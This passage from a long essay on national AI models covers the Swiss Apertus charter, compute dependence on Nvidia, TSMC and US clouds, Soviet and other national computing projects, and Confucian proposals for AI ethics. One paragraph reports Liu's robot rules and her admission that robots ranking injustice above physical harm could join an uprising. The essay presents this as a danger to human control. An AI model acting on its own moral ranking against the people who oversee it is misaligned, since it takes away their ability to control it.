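This shows that respondents find the Charter acceptable, but it is little evidence that the Charter is distinctively Swiss. Articles on accuracy, courtesy and preventing harm would probably rate well anywhere, and the team surveyed nobody abroad for comparison. Respondents ranked the article on collective decision-making, the closest to Swiss political tradition, among the less important ones. They also judged finished articles rather than proposing their own, although the developers plan to open the Charter to wider participation.

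A second problem is that training relied on a Chinese model to apply the Charter. The team collected 72,698 controversial questions, had several models answer them, and used Qwen3-32B to score how well each answer fitted the Charter. Where an article is vague, what counts as Swiss depends on Qwen's scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the scoring with answers that they had Qwen make progressively worse. This tests whether Qwen gives worse answers lower scores, but not whether Swiss people would agree with its scores on contested answers.

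The developers of a national model also decide whose language it includes. When building Amália, Simplício and colleagues filtered out Brazilian websites and rewarded *comboio* over *trem* for "train". They had good reason, since models favour Brazilian forms even when instructed not to. But many Brazilians live in Portugal, and a public service that used Amália would be correcting their Portuguese. A national model does not have to make a country's language more uniform. For Romansh, the Apertus team collected examples in all six written varieties instead of only the common standard.

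Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) describes plans in Qatar for AI that reflects the country's "cultural identity", including an agreement between the Qatar Foundation and the American company Scale AI on training and research. Most of Qatar's residents are foreign workers, so a model that reflected the identity of Qatari citizens would represent a small minority of its likely users.

A government can go further and make one version of its culture compulsory. Since August 2023, China has applied a rule that content generated by services for the Chinese public should embody "core socialist values". The twelve official values include democracy and freedom as well as patriotism. Few people would reject these words, so the rule's effect depends on how the Chinese state interprets them. The questionnaire results suggest that the rule need not make a model's everyday moral outlook Chinese,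 but it can still determine which political questions the model will discuss.

A ministry that fixes the values of every chatbot is close to what Hui fears from localism and nationalism. He wants communities to invent technologies for their own places, and such a ministry would take away that freedom just as a foreign company would. A defender of national models could answer that somebody has to set a model's values, and that citizens can at least vote out a government, but not Meta.

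That answer is good for countries with free elections and published rules. It also helps if people can modify the model. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model did this better than one of Meta's models. The danger is greatest where the law imposes the same values on every model, because people then have no domestic model with different values. A government that only pays for one model among many has much less power over what people read.

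### Where the models differ from general ones

The table places six cases on the levels of difference. It leaves out hardware, since most of these models ran on Nvidia's chips.

| Model | Clearly different | Much the same | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 | Outputs; data and language, except the tokenizer; ownership of the adapted weights | Learning method | Value targets; internal representations |
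| Amália | Outputs; data and language; ownership and purpose | Learning method | Value targets; internal representations |
| Apertus | Value targets; data and language; ownership and purpose | Learning method, with one change | Internal representations; how far outputs reflect Swiss values |
| Soofi S | Data and language; ownership and purpose | Learning method | Outputs; value targets; internal representations |
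| A.X K1 | Data and language; ownership and purpose | Learning method | Outputs; value targets; internal representations |
| Chariot-1 | Data and language, including a shared alphabet; ownership and purpose | Learning method, with cheaper training | Outputs; value targets; internal representations |

The one change in Apertus's learning method follows from its purpose. A model that practises predicting every token of a book may learn to recite it, which can harm the author. Apertus therefore learned with the "goldfish" loss,

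L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the *i*-th token, Gᵢ is 0 for about 2% of tokens and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of ones. The model gets no practice at the tokens marked 0. The 50 tokens before each position determine the mark, so the same gaps recur whenever the passage does.

In tests, Apertus was no better at reciting books that appeared up to 128 times in its training data than books that never appeared there. The exceptions were famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web has many copies of these with different line breaks, which change where the gaps fall, so the model can learn the text missing from one copy from another.

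Apertus's gaps and Chariot-1's alphabet are small changes to a standard design, but they come closer to meeting Hui's test of knowledge and purpose than a charter or a new set of fine-tuning examples does. The alphabet uses knowledge of how Indian scripts relate to one another. The gaps protect writers, a purpose most developers have not built into their training. Only the alphabet is local, however, because developers anywhere could adopt the goldfish loss for the same reason the Swiss did.

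## Dependence on a few chip and cloud suppliers

A national model can have its own data, owner and values and still need foreign hardware. SK Telecom built A.X K1 to rely less on foreign models, but CNAS reports that it trained the model on Nvidia H200 processors, even though the consortium included Rebellions, a Korean AI chip designer. Such dependence could let outsiders decide who may build a model, and it could also make all models alike. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

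### From chip design to rented processor

The H200 is an *accelerator*, a chip that does very many simple multiplications at once. Graphics processors are the main type of accelerator, and TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* estimates that Nvidia has 88% of the world market for those used in AI. According to Quartz, its only serious rival, AMD, is also American, as are Dell and Supermicro, which make most of the servers that hold the chips.

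Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

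HHI = Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is company *i*'s share in percent. Ten equal companies would give 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. These three foundries alone give about 5,320, and the American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The shares cover chips of every kind. For the most advanced ones, TRENDS Group puts TSMC above 90%.

To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

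An accelerator also needs fast memory nearby to hold the model's weights. Each Nvidia H200 has about 140 gigabytes. A.X K1 has 519 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it takes four H200s just to hold the model. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. South Korea depends on Nvidia for accelerators, but it also supplies much of the memory Nvidia needs to make them.

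Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own software. The World Bank attributes Nvidia's lead partly to CUDA and partly to the company's early start. Code tuned for CUDA usually needs rewriting and testing before it runs well on another company's chips, so a developer who leaves Nvidia has to replace software as well as hardware.

Many developers rent processors instead of buying them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). In the third quarter, Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. The market is competitive, but much of the competition is between American companies. *How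 Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies also operate 48% of these, weighted by investment.

### Three tests of compute sovereignty

Whether a country controls its computing power depends on the test used. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) proposes three: whether the data centres are on the country's territory, whether domestic companies own them, and whether domestic companies supply the accelerators.

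The researchers applied the tests to nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. They checked the companies' customer websites to see which chips each location offered at the end of 2024, according to a 2025 New York Times article by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, reprinted in the NZ Herald. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centres, 132 of which had accelerators. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* gives the result of the third test.

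| Test | Countries that pass |
|---|---|
| Data centres on its territory | 33, of which 24 have chips suited to training |
| Domestic owner | The United States, China and "a handful of European countries" |
| Domestic accelerators | The United States and China |

The European companies ran only six of the 132 regions. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa was the only African one. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a model for African languages, rents processors on other continents. Its employees use them mostly in the morning, when American programmers are asleep and the connection is faster.

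A country with no data centres at home has to rely on foreign laws and long cables. If foreign companies own its data centres, it may lose control of its data, because the United States and China can both compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. If its data centres use foreign accelerators and the supplier stops selling, the chips it already has keep working, but the country falls behind as they age.

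Access to a foreign model over the internet can end much faster. The cut-off that alarmed German developers in June 2026 seems to have resulted from an American export-control order. According to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, the order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, Fable and Mythos. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* says the order reportedly affected even the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models.

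The counts leave out smaller cloud companies and privately owned processors, such as those SK Telecom bought for A.X K1. The OECD, which worked with Oxford researchers on the same method, notes that it shows which types of chip a location has but not how many. A country therefore passes the first test whether it has a hundred accelerators or a hundred thousand.

The third test also extends only to chip design, so the United States passes it even though TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. The United States would probably fail a fabrication test for most of its AI chips. CNAS concludes that no country can fully control everything that the most advanced AI needs.

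### What Europe's money can buy

Europe is a good test of whether money can buy independence, because it is rich and has said it wants to be less dependent. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Commission plans seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said technological sovereignty more broadly would need at least €500 billion. According to EUbusiness, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030.

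That is a long way from where Europe stands. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated in June that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together had less computing power than a single site in Indiana that serves Amazon and Anthropic. The target is also a share of a growing total. If Europe's share is now s, and the world's capacity grows by a factor g, Europe's own capacity has to grow by a factor of

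(0.15 / s) × g.

CNAS estimates that 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, so Europe's share is below 10%. If that share were 5% and world capacity grew tenfold by 2030, Europe would need thirty times its present capacity to hold 15% of the total. The €30 billion for gigafactories is about a tenth of what five American companies pledged to spend in 2025 alone, much of it on AI infrastructure.

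Even if Europe reached 15%, it would pass only some of the tests. *Sorting for Sovereignty*, a newsletter essay, reports that France's Mistral borrowed $830 million to install nearly 14,000 Nvidia chips near Paris, as part of what it called "an independent AI stack". The data centre would be in France and run by a French company, which satisfies the first two tests but not the third. Amazon has invested €7.8 billion in a European cloud based in Germany and separated it from the rest of its business, but this satisfies only the first test because Amazon still owns the cloud. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products give customers more control over infrastructure and data but often shift their dependence rather than end it.

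Regulation can help with ownership. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. Tech Policy Press's *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes the Act's aim as keeping non-European providers out of sensitive work. This would guarantee European cloud companies some customers, but it would not give them a European accelerator to buy. Money spent on Nvidia's chips strengthens Nvidia and brings more programmers to CUDA.

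Europe does have ASML, whose machines TSMC needs to make the most advanced chips. ASML's monopoly gives Europe some bargaining power, but less than it might suggest, because Europe does not decide alone who can buy the machines. Under American pressure, ASML is barred from selling its most advanced ones to China.

Money can buy data centres fairly quickly and, together with regulation, can probably create European cloud companies of some size. There is little sign yet that it can produce a competitive accelerator, which would take years of work on design, software and manufacturing.

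### China's second supply chain

China has gone furthest toward replacing the whole supply chain with its own. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) traces the country's policy of technological self-sufficiency to a 2006 national plan, which was followed by the "Made in China 2025" plan and state investment funds. Yet Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market rose to nearly half only after the American export controls of 2022.

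In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, says the controls created an acute "sense of urgency". This seems plausible, since sixteen years of plans had achieved much less. But market share exaggerates the change. Suppose Chinese companies sell 10 chips and foreign companies sell 90. If controls cut foreign sales to 10, the Chinese share rises from 10% to 50%, even though Chinese companies sell no more chips than before. Chinese production has probably grown too, since SMIC's revenue rose 20% in a single quarter of 2026, although SMIC makes many kinds of chips.

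DeepSeek V4 is optimized for Huawei's Ascend chips, but it may not have been trained on them. Running a model takes one server or a few, while training takes thousands of processors that exchange results for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can hold up the rest. Chen says that DeepSeek did not train V4 on Nvidia hardware, but cites no source. If true, this would be much stronger evidence of a complete Chinese supply chain than V4's optimization for Ascend. The training of A.X K1 is far better documented, including the type and number of chips and how long it took.

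Chinese cloud companies were still using American chips abroad at the end of 2024. Sixteen of the 19 cloud regions they ran outside China had Nvidia accelerators, some bought before the American restrictions. This may change. Satariano and Mozur report that African policymakers have discussed adding Huawei's chips to existing data centres, which would give them a second supplier.

However, China may also set conditions. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites or apps, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. A country that moved from American to Chinese suppliers could therefore exchange one government's controls for another's. It would be safest with weights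 it had already downloaded and could run on either country's chips.

### A different system or a duplicate

If Chinese companies can design, make and program accelerators without American help, there will be two supply chains for large language models. Whether these count as two technical systems depends on the tests drawn from Hui. The second chain would make a clear difference on the test of control, because no single government could then cut everyone off, but much less difference on the tests of knowledge and purpose. An Ascend chip does the same kind of arithmetic as an H200, and engineers can move a trained model from one to the other by adapting the software. Users may not notice the change if the model's answers stay the same.

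In Hui's terms, this second chain is mostly a duplicate, like the Soviet Union's copies of IBM computers. The models it produces can still be used for the same tasks, such as writing advertisements, even if the chain itself has a different purpose, which is to make China independent.

A duplicate is still useful, even if it does nothing new, because it gives people an alternative if one supplier changes its terms or shuts down.

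### Shared chips and shared purposes

Critics of monotechnology may want to draw a stronger conclusion from all this, roughly as follows:

1. Nearly all localized models need the same few suppliers.
2. Those suppliers and their governments can refuse to sell or can impose conditions.
3. So most communities do not fully control their models.
4. So their models will rest on the same knowledge and serve the same purposes.

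The evidence supports the first three steps well, but the fourth does not follow from them. AI Singapore and SK Telecom used the same type of Nvidia processor for models with different languages, data and owners, and using that processor did not force either model to favour personal freedom over duty to parents.

The comparison with paper also shows how a supplier could influence content. For decades after 1935, the Mexican government controlled the supply of newsprint through a state company, and a newspaper that criticized the government too strongly risked running short. So far, the known conditions on AI chips mostly concern other suppliers, not model outputs. In one deal with the Biden administration, for example, an Emirati company promised to exclude Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia's and Microsoft's. But a government that can withhold chips could also demand changes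 to a model's values.

Chips are also less neutral than paper, which costs the same whatever a printer puts on it. If a method needs N operations, the chip can do r operations per hour at best, the method keeps a fraction u of the chip busy, and an hour costs p, the total cost is

C = pN / (ru).

Language models consist largely of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, so they use a fairly large share of its capacity. A method that handles each case by different rules, one step after another, would leave most of the chip idle. If the language model used 40% of the chip's capacity and the other method used 2%, the same number of operations would cost twenty times as much with the other method. These figures are invented, but the effect is real and discourages people from trying unusual methods. CUDA strengthens the effect because programmers have already written and tuned its software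 for the usual methods.

Shared hardware limits the choice of learning method more than the choice of data or values. A community can train a chatbot with different values on Nvidia's chips at the usual price, but it may have to pay far more for a machine that learns in a fundamentally different way. Huawei's chips would not help much, because Huawei designed them for the same matrix multiplications as Nvidia's.

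## National computing programmes that diverged and then converged

Several countries have built computers or networks that differed from American ones far more than a Huawei chip differs from an Nvidia chip. Most of these projects ended, and their countries adopted designs already common elsewhere. The projects are useful evidence on whether separate technical systems can last, because their outcomes are known.

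### Setun, a computer that counted in threes

In 1956 the Soviet mathematician Sergei Sobolev started a project at Moscow State University to build a small, cheap computer for schools, laboratories and factories. Brousentsov, Maslov and colleagues, in *Development of ternary computers at Moscow State University*, recall that a young team had a working machine, Setun, by December 1958. Instead of binary digits it used ternary ones, or trits, with the values −1, 0 and +1. It represented 5 as + − −, because 9 − 3 − 1 = 5. Reversing every sign gives −5, so negative numbers need no special treatment. The machine could also round a number simply by dropping its last digits, since these never add up to more than

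1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

of a unit in the last place kept.

There is a theoretical case for base 3 too. If the hardware for a digit costs in proportion to the number of values the digit can take, then handling numbers up to N in base b costs

C(b) = b × ln N / ln b.

Among whole numbers this is lowest at b = 3, about 5% below binary. Setun's memory did not achieve this saving. *SETUN's reflections* reprints the reports of American computer scientists who saw the machine in 1958 and 1959 and learned that no three-state component was available. Each trit therefore took up two magnetic cores, which left one of their four possible states unused. The 36 cores of an 18-trit word could have held any of about 69 billion values in binary, but only 387 million in ternary. Brousentsov and colleagues say the ternary logic circuits needed less equipment and power than binary ones, which may have made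 up for some of the waste.

The Soviet Union built only 50 Setuns, and 30 of them went to universities and colleges. Production stopped in 1965 while customers were still ordering, and the binary machine that replaced Setun cost more than 2.5 times as much for the same performance. The designers blame officials who disliked an unplanned invention from a university. They are not neutral, but technical failure is unlikely to be the reason if customers really were still ordering. Research stopped after a successor, Setun 70, appeared in 1970.

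### A network for the planned economy

In the late 1950s Colonel Anatoly Kitov proposed a network of computing centres that would process military data in wartime and economic data in peacetime. The historian Gerovitch writes in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military did not want civilian work on its facilities.

Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, then designed a civilian network called OGAS. It would have collected data from workplaces across the country so that planners could adjust production quickly. The New East Digital Archive says that the plan called for 20 billion rubles and 300,000 operators, and that electronic receipts would have made money unnecessary. No Western network had that purpose. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, dates the discussion of OGAS to 1962–1970 and says that the proposal was partly rejected.

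In the 1970s the Soviet government computerized management anyway, but without changing who held power. According to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), the industrial ministries did not want to share information, so each built its own incompatible system. The number of documents in circulation rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s, or 3,000 per citizen. Gerovitch blames computerization for the increase, though he does not separate its effect from that of a growing bureaucracy.

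Opponents inside the Soviet state defeated OGAS, rather than a better foreign network. The ministries had many incompatible systems, but these relied on the same knowledge and served much the same purpose, which shows that technical variety can be worthless. OGAS would have served a different purpose, but it would probably have failed the test of control because one state would have owned the whole network.

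### Soviet and American ideas about thinking

*Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (Hui, 2024) collects regional histories of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In a chapter on AI, Gerovitch argues that American and Soviet researchers both sought universal laws of thought and built their own everyday experience into their models.

The Americans Allen Newell and Herbert Simon treated solving a problem as finding a way through a maze. Their program started from an initial state, chose among branches, and used rules of thumb to avoid trying every path. The psychologist Veniamin Pushkin and the mathematician Dmitrii Pospelov, who began working together in Moscow in 1964, thought this left out the most important step, building a model of the situation. Pushkin tracked chess players' eye movements and concluded that each player builds a personal model of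 the position instead of searching a ready-made tree. Pospelov and Pushkin gave the example of making four equilateral triangles from six matches. Nobody can do it on a flat table, however well they search, but it is easy once they think of building a pyramid. Pospelov's team used programs that modelled situations in this way to control loading at a seaport.

Their colleague Mikhail Tsetlin studied simple automata that play games without knowing the rules. In a standard version, the automaton repeats an action and keeps a count that rises with each reward, up to a limit, and falls with each penalty. When the count runs out, the automaton tries another action. With a limit of ten, it can take ten penalties in a row to make it switch. Tsetlin found that the faster the rules change, the lower the best limit is. He also found that automata that pooled their winnings and shared them equally could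 earn more on average, but only if the limit was high enough, because pooling hides which action earned the reward.

Gerovitch connects these models to daily life. Americans chose between brands in a supermarket, whereas Soviet citizens had to find a washing machine through friends of relatives, under a government whose rules kept changing. The parallel is striking, and Tsetlin himself joked about the political meaning of his results, but it is partly a matter of interpretation. Some Soviet researchers accepted the maze model, and the mathematicians also had a technical reason to prefer automata that react only to their surroundings. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, or 4,950 for a hundred parts.

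Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, places Soviet AI of the 1970s and 1980s in a wider movement to rationalize government. This is in slight tension with Gerovitch's emphasis on intellectuals who wanted to escape control. Both accounts may be right, since the same researcher could value independence and still automate a port for the state.

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a difference in technical knowledge. The two groups disagreed about what a machine has to do to solve a problem, which is a difference in learning method. The disagreement remained between research programmes and never led to a separate computer industry. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 then removed much of the funding and many of the institutions behind it.

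### Why the Soviet Union copied IBM

In 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Soviet factories were making many models that were incompatible with one another. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) describes the best of them, the BESM-6, as home-grown technology close to the Western state of the art. The 1966 economic plan called for a compatible Soviet series, first known as Ryad and later as the Unified System.

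In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, explains that the Soviet Union chose IBM's design because it had very little general-purpose software of its own, and an exact copy of System/360 could run IBM's. For this reason, a commission stressed in January 1967 that the copy had to be exact. IBM's design was also well documented, and some of the documentation was available in ordinary Soviet bookshops. Until the end of 1969 the government also considered cheaper licences from the British company ICL and the German company Siemens, but the foreign currency did not arrive in time.

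Levin adds that companies in several countries had accepted nearly the same design, which he found very convincing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four companies had largely borrowed the design. The American company RCA had modelled its Spectra 70 series on System/360, and the British and German machines were based on RCA's.

*How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to give a less flattering account. By 1967 Soviet leaders had acknowledged that earlier measures had failed and that the gap with advanced countries was growing. They then ignored other options from leading scientists, which Bodrova and Kalinov blame on departmental self-interest and a failure to see how important computers were. Levin has an obvious interest in defending his project, but his point about software is specific and plausible, and it gives a good reason to join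 an existing family of computers. Money and timing seem to explain much of why that family was IBM's rather than ICL's.

The CIA reported that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969. The plan was for 35,000 machines across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. According to a forum post, *RYAD*, the bloc eventually installed more than 15,000, few of them fully compatible with IBM's. Copying existing designs also meant that Soviet computers would always come out later than the originals.

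### Chile, France and Japan

**Cybersyn** (1971–1973) was a system for managing Chile's nationalized industries, which the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's socialist government. Factories sent production figures by telex to a single American-made mainframe in Santiago, where software looked for unusual changes. If it found one, the factory had a set time to solve the problem before the system alerted the next level of management. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the trucks still running. Cybersyn used ordinary equipment but was distinctive in its purpose and organization. The military coup of 1973 ended the experiment, according to the MIT Press Reader's summary of the historian Eden Medina's account, so nobody can know whether it would have worked for longer.

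**Minitel** (1982–2012) grew out of French concern about dependence on American computing. The state telephone company gave subscribers a small terminal, at first to replace the printed directory, and people used it to book trains, bank and chat. At its peak, Minitel had more than six million terminals. The company charged for services through the telephone bill and passed on a share to whoever ran them, much as app stores do now. The World Wide Web eventually offered pictures, far more services and contact with the rest of the world. Minitel still lasted thirty years, which suggests that a rich state can keep a separate network going for a long time if it pays for the terminals.

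**The Fifth Generation project** (1982–1992) was a Japanese government programme, costing about 54 billion yen, to build computers for logical reasoning. Its designers measured speed in inferences per second rather than arithmetical operations. The machines worked, but ordinary processors improved faster because their much larger sales paid for development, and few programmers wanted to learn the project's special language. Although the project was national, its basic idea of programming in logic came from researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh.

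**TRON** is a family of operating-system designs that Ken Sakamura of the University of Tokyo began in 1984. One version was for personal computers, and Japan planned to use it in schools. In 1989 the US Trade Representative listed TRON as a possible trade barrier, which carried a threat of sanctions, and companies withdrew their support. The US soon lifted the threat, but the school plan did not recover. NEC, which dominated the Japanese market, also contributed to the failure, although people often blame American pressure alone. It had been reluctant from the start because its computers already ran Microsoft's MS-DOS and a large library of programs.

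### What survived

TRON survived in embedded devices, the computers built into products such as cameras, phones and car engines. Drivers never install programs on a car's engine controller, so the manufacturer can use any operating system that is cheap and reliable. In 2018 the engineering association IEEE adopted an international standard based on a version of TRON.

Programmers made it possible to write Chinese on a standard keyboard by turning typing into a kind of search. The keyboard has 26 letters, while several thousand Chinese characters are in common use, and some reformers had thought that China would have to give up its script. With the pinyin method, a user types the sound of a word in Latin letters and picks from the characters that the software offers. Ignoring tones, there are about 400 syllables for some 7,000 common characters, or about 17 characters per syllable, so the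 software has to use context to guess well. The Wubi method of 1983 uses the shapes of characters instead. Its codes have up to four letters from 25 keys, and the 25⁴ (390,625) possible four-letter codes are more than enough for every character.

Input methods kept Chinese writing in use without a separate Chinese computer. This strengthens the earlier objection, illustrated by scripture on a smartphone, that one technical system can support several ways of life. Chinese speakers also had to invent these methods deliberately, as Hui would expect.

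In 2018 the Norwegian computer scientist Ole-Christoffer Granmo unexpectedly revived Tsetlin's automata by using them to build the Tsetlin machine, which learns logical rules instead of the weights of a neural network. The method is niche, but it shows that a documented technical idea can outlast the state and industry around it.

### A general tendency or a series of defeats

The table separates the causes. The judgements are rough, and historians would argue about several of them.

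| Case | Level of difference | Main cause of its end | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setun | Hardware | Political defeat | No three-state memory component |
| OGAS | Ownership and purpose | Political defeat | Cost |
| Soviet AI | Learning method | Loss of funding and institutions | Scarce computer time |
| Soviet computers before the Unified System | Hardware and its software | Software compatibility | Economies of scale; rivalry between departments |
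| Cybersyn | Ownership and purpose | Political defeat, by a coup | American economic pressure |
| Minitel | Ownership; network design | Network effects | Technical inferiority by the 1990s |
| Fifth Generation | Reasoning method; hardware | Economies of scale | Little software; slower progress |
| TRON on personal computers | Software | Software compatibility | Trade pressure |

The variety of causes could support doubts that technodiversity can last, because if separate systems keep disappearing for different reasons, a general technical tendency may be behind all the disappearances. A counterargument is that three of the eight ended mainly because of political decisions that might have gone the other way. People at the time did not think the outcome was settled either. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics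 would bring "a tremendous advantage". The list is also biased, because most of its projects are well known for having ended.

A model that the economist Brian Arthur published in 1989 suggests that each side is right about a different question. Suppose there are two types of computer, A and B, with n_A and n_B users. A buyer values A at

a + r·n_A

and B at

b + r·n_B,

where a and b are how well each machine suits that buyer, and r is the benefit from each additional user, through shared programs, spare parts and advice. Even a buyer who prefers B will choose A once

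n_A − n_B > (b − a)/r.

If a buyer prefers B by 10 points and r is 0.01, a lead of just over 1,000 users for A is enough to make them choose A. Once A's lead is large enough to win over B's keenest supporters, everyone buys A. But the early lead may come from luck, subsidies or a trade threat, so the winner may not be the better machine.

Systems therefore tend to converge where r is large, but which one wins depends on power and chance. Where r is close to zero, as with car engines, different systems can coexist indefinitely. The model does not cover Cybersyn or OGAS, which never had to compete for buyers.

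Binary memory may well be a technical tendency, like the roundness of wheels, because simple components with two stable states are easy to make, and even Setun's designers had to use them. IBM's instruction codes, by contrast, are a technical fact. They have no natural advantage and spread because IBM sold many computers and other people copied them. The Unified System is therefore poor evidence that technology has only one path, though it does show that leaving a path others share puts a community at a serious disadvantage.

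### Cosmologies or institutions

Hui's stronger claim is that technologies can rest on different understandings of the world, and this history gives it only modest support. The designers of Setun thought that ternary logic agreed better with nature and with informal human thought, but they cite a Western philosopher, Aristotle, for this view. New East Digital Archive reports that Glushkov was captivated by Russian cosmism, a movement that hoped for immortality, and believed that people might one day upload their personalities to a computer. This cosmology may have inspired him to think on a grand scale, but a network for planning production could have looked much the same without it.

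In most of the other cases, institutions explain the difference more directly than beliefs about the cosmos do. Soviet models of thought reflected the shortages and censorship of a political system. Cybersyn reflected a socialist government's factories and a British consultant's theory of management, while Minitel reflected a state telephone monopoly. Chinese input methods reflect a script, which people with different beliefs about the cosmos can share.

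In the introduction to his collection, Hui calls it "futile to assign a nationality to cybernetics" because it aims to be a universal science, but he says that it has to take root in particular places or remain an abstraction. He also notes that socialists, communists and free-market liberals could all apply it to management. He cites Gerovitch's work on Soviet AI in the last chapter of *Machine and Sovereignty*, where he discusses technodiversity. The history fits Hui's moderate position. It shows that one body of ideas can lead to different machines and models in different places, which falls short of a plurality of cosmotechnics.

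A local version is not necessarily a good one either. Hui's introduction describes China's one-child policy as an implicit application of cybernetics. The policy responded to what the Chinese government saw as a local problem, and it did enormous harm. Supporters of technodiversity therefore need a way to judge the purposes a local technology serves, as well as a reason to want more local technologies.

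## Confucian and other relational proposals for AI ethics

Most computing programmes that diverged from American designs reflected institutions, shortages or writing systems more than ideas about how to live. Some philosophers and roboticists want AI designers to start from such ideas. Most of their proposals draw on Confucian ethics, and a few on Ubuntu or Buddhism.

### Roles, ritual and harmony

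*Role ethics* is the view that duties arise from relationships, such as those of parent, teacher or friend. *Confucian Role Ethics*, by Rosemont and Ames, presents it as an interpretation of Confucius in which people become persons by living their roles well with others. *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) gives the example of a father who learns what a good father is from his daughter, not from books. "Father" is therefore a standard as well as a description. The classical texts list five basic relationships: parent and child, siblings, husband and wife, ruler and minister, and friends.

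*Li* (ritual) is the proper conduct and attitude that go with a role, including everyday manners. *Ren* (humaneness) is the highest virtue, a care for others that people show through *li*.

*He* (harmony) means ordering differences so that they complement each other, without making them uniform. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, the gentleman harmonizes, while the petty person merely agrees. The *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle, compares mere agreement to seasoning water with more water. Wong (2011), in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*, cites the philosopher Chenyang Li's view that harmony and disharmony work in Confucian thought much as right and wrong do elsewhere. Wong treats harmony as a process because it takes continual negotiation as situations change.

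### Rituals and rules for machines

Wong proposes judging a technology by whether it helps people fulfil their roles. An assessment of online friendship, for instance, would start from what friends owe each other. In *Rituals and machines* (2019), he argues that machines should become part of rituals, in response to the worry that technology erodes people's moral skills. Zhu and colleagues report an example he gave in an interview, a setting that makes Amazon's Alexa respond only to polite requests. A child who has to say "please" to hear a song practises a small ritual every day, though the child may learn only that the word makes Alexa respond. Zhu and colleagues add that a refusal from a father may affect a child differently from a refusal by a stranger, so the effect of Alexa's refusal depends largely on its role in the family.

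*Confucian Robotic Ethics* (Liu, 2023) proposes seven rules for robots. The first is that a robot must fulfil its assigned role, and the second is that it should not impose on people what they least want if it has other options. The rest require it to be trustworthy, flexible, humble and respectful, and to help people who are trying to become better while refusing to help with evil projects. The robot would also learn from a databank of what virtuous people have done.

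Liu tests the rules on a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. She concludes that a robot driving the trolley should divert it, but a robot passing by should not. A utilitarian robot would do the same thing in either position. A drawback of Liu's first rule is that a self-driving car must not hit a tree to spare a school bus, because its role is to keep its driver safe. To follow the second rule, a robot needs a programmed ranking of what people least want. Liu accepts that if injustice ranks as worse than physical harm, robots could conceivably join an uprising. That possibility should alarm anyone who wants robots to stay under human control.

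Zhu and colleagues have tested a small part of the role-based approach. A robot instructor asked to help with cheating could appeal to a norm ("Wouldn't that be cheating?") or to its role ("Would a good instructor do that?"). In their preliminary results, people thought that robots giving role-based replies fulfilled their roles better. But there was no sign that these replies made people reflect more on their own conduct, which is the effect a Confucian designer would most want. Zhu and colleagues suspect that they did not allow enough for culture, context and time.

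### An illness kept from a child

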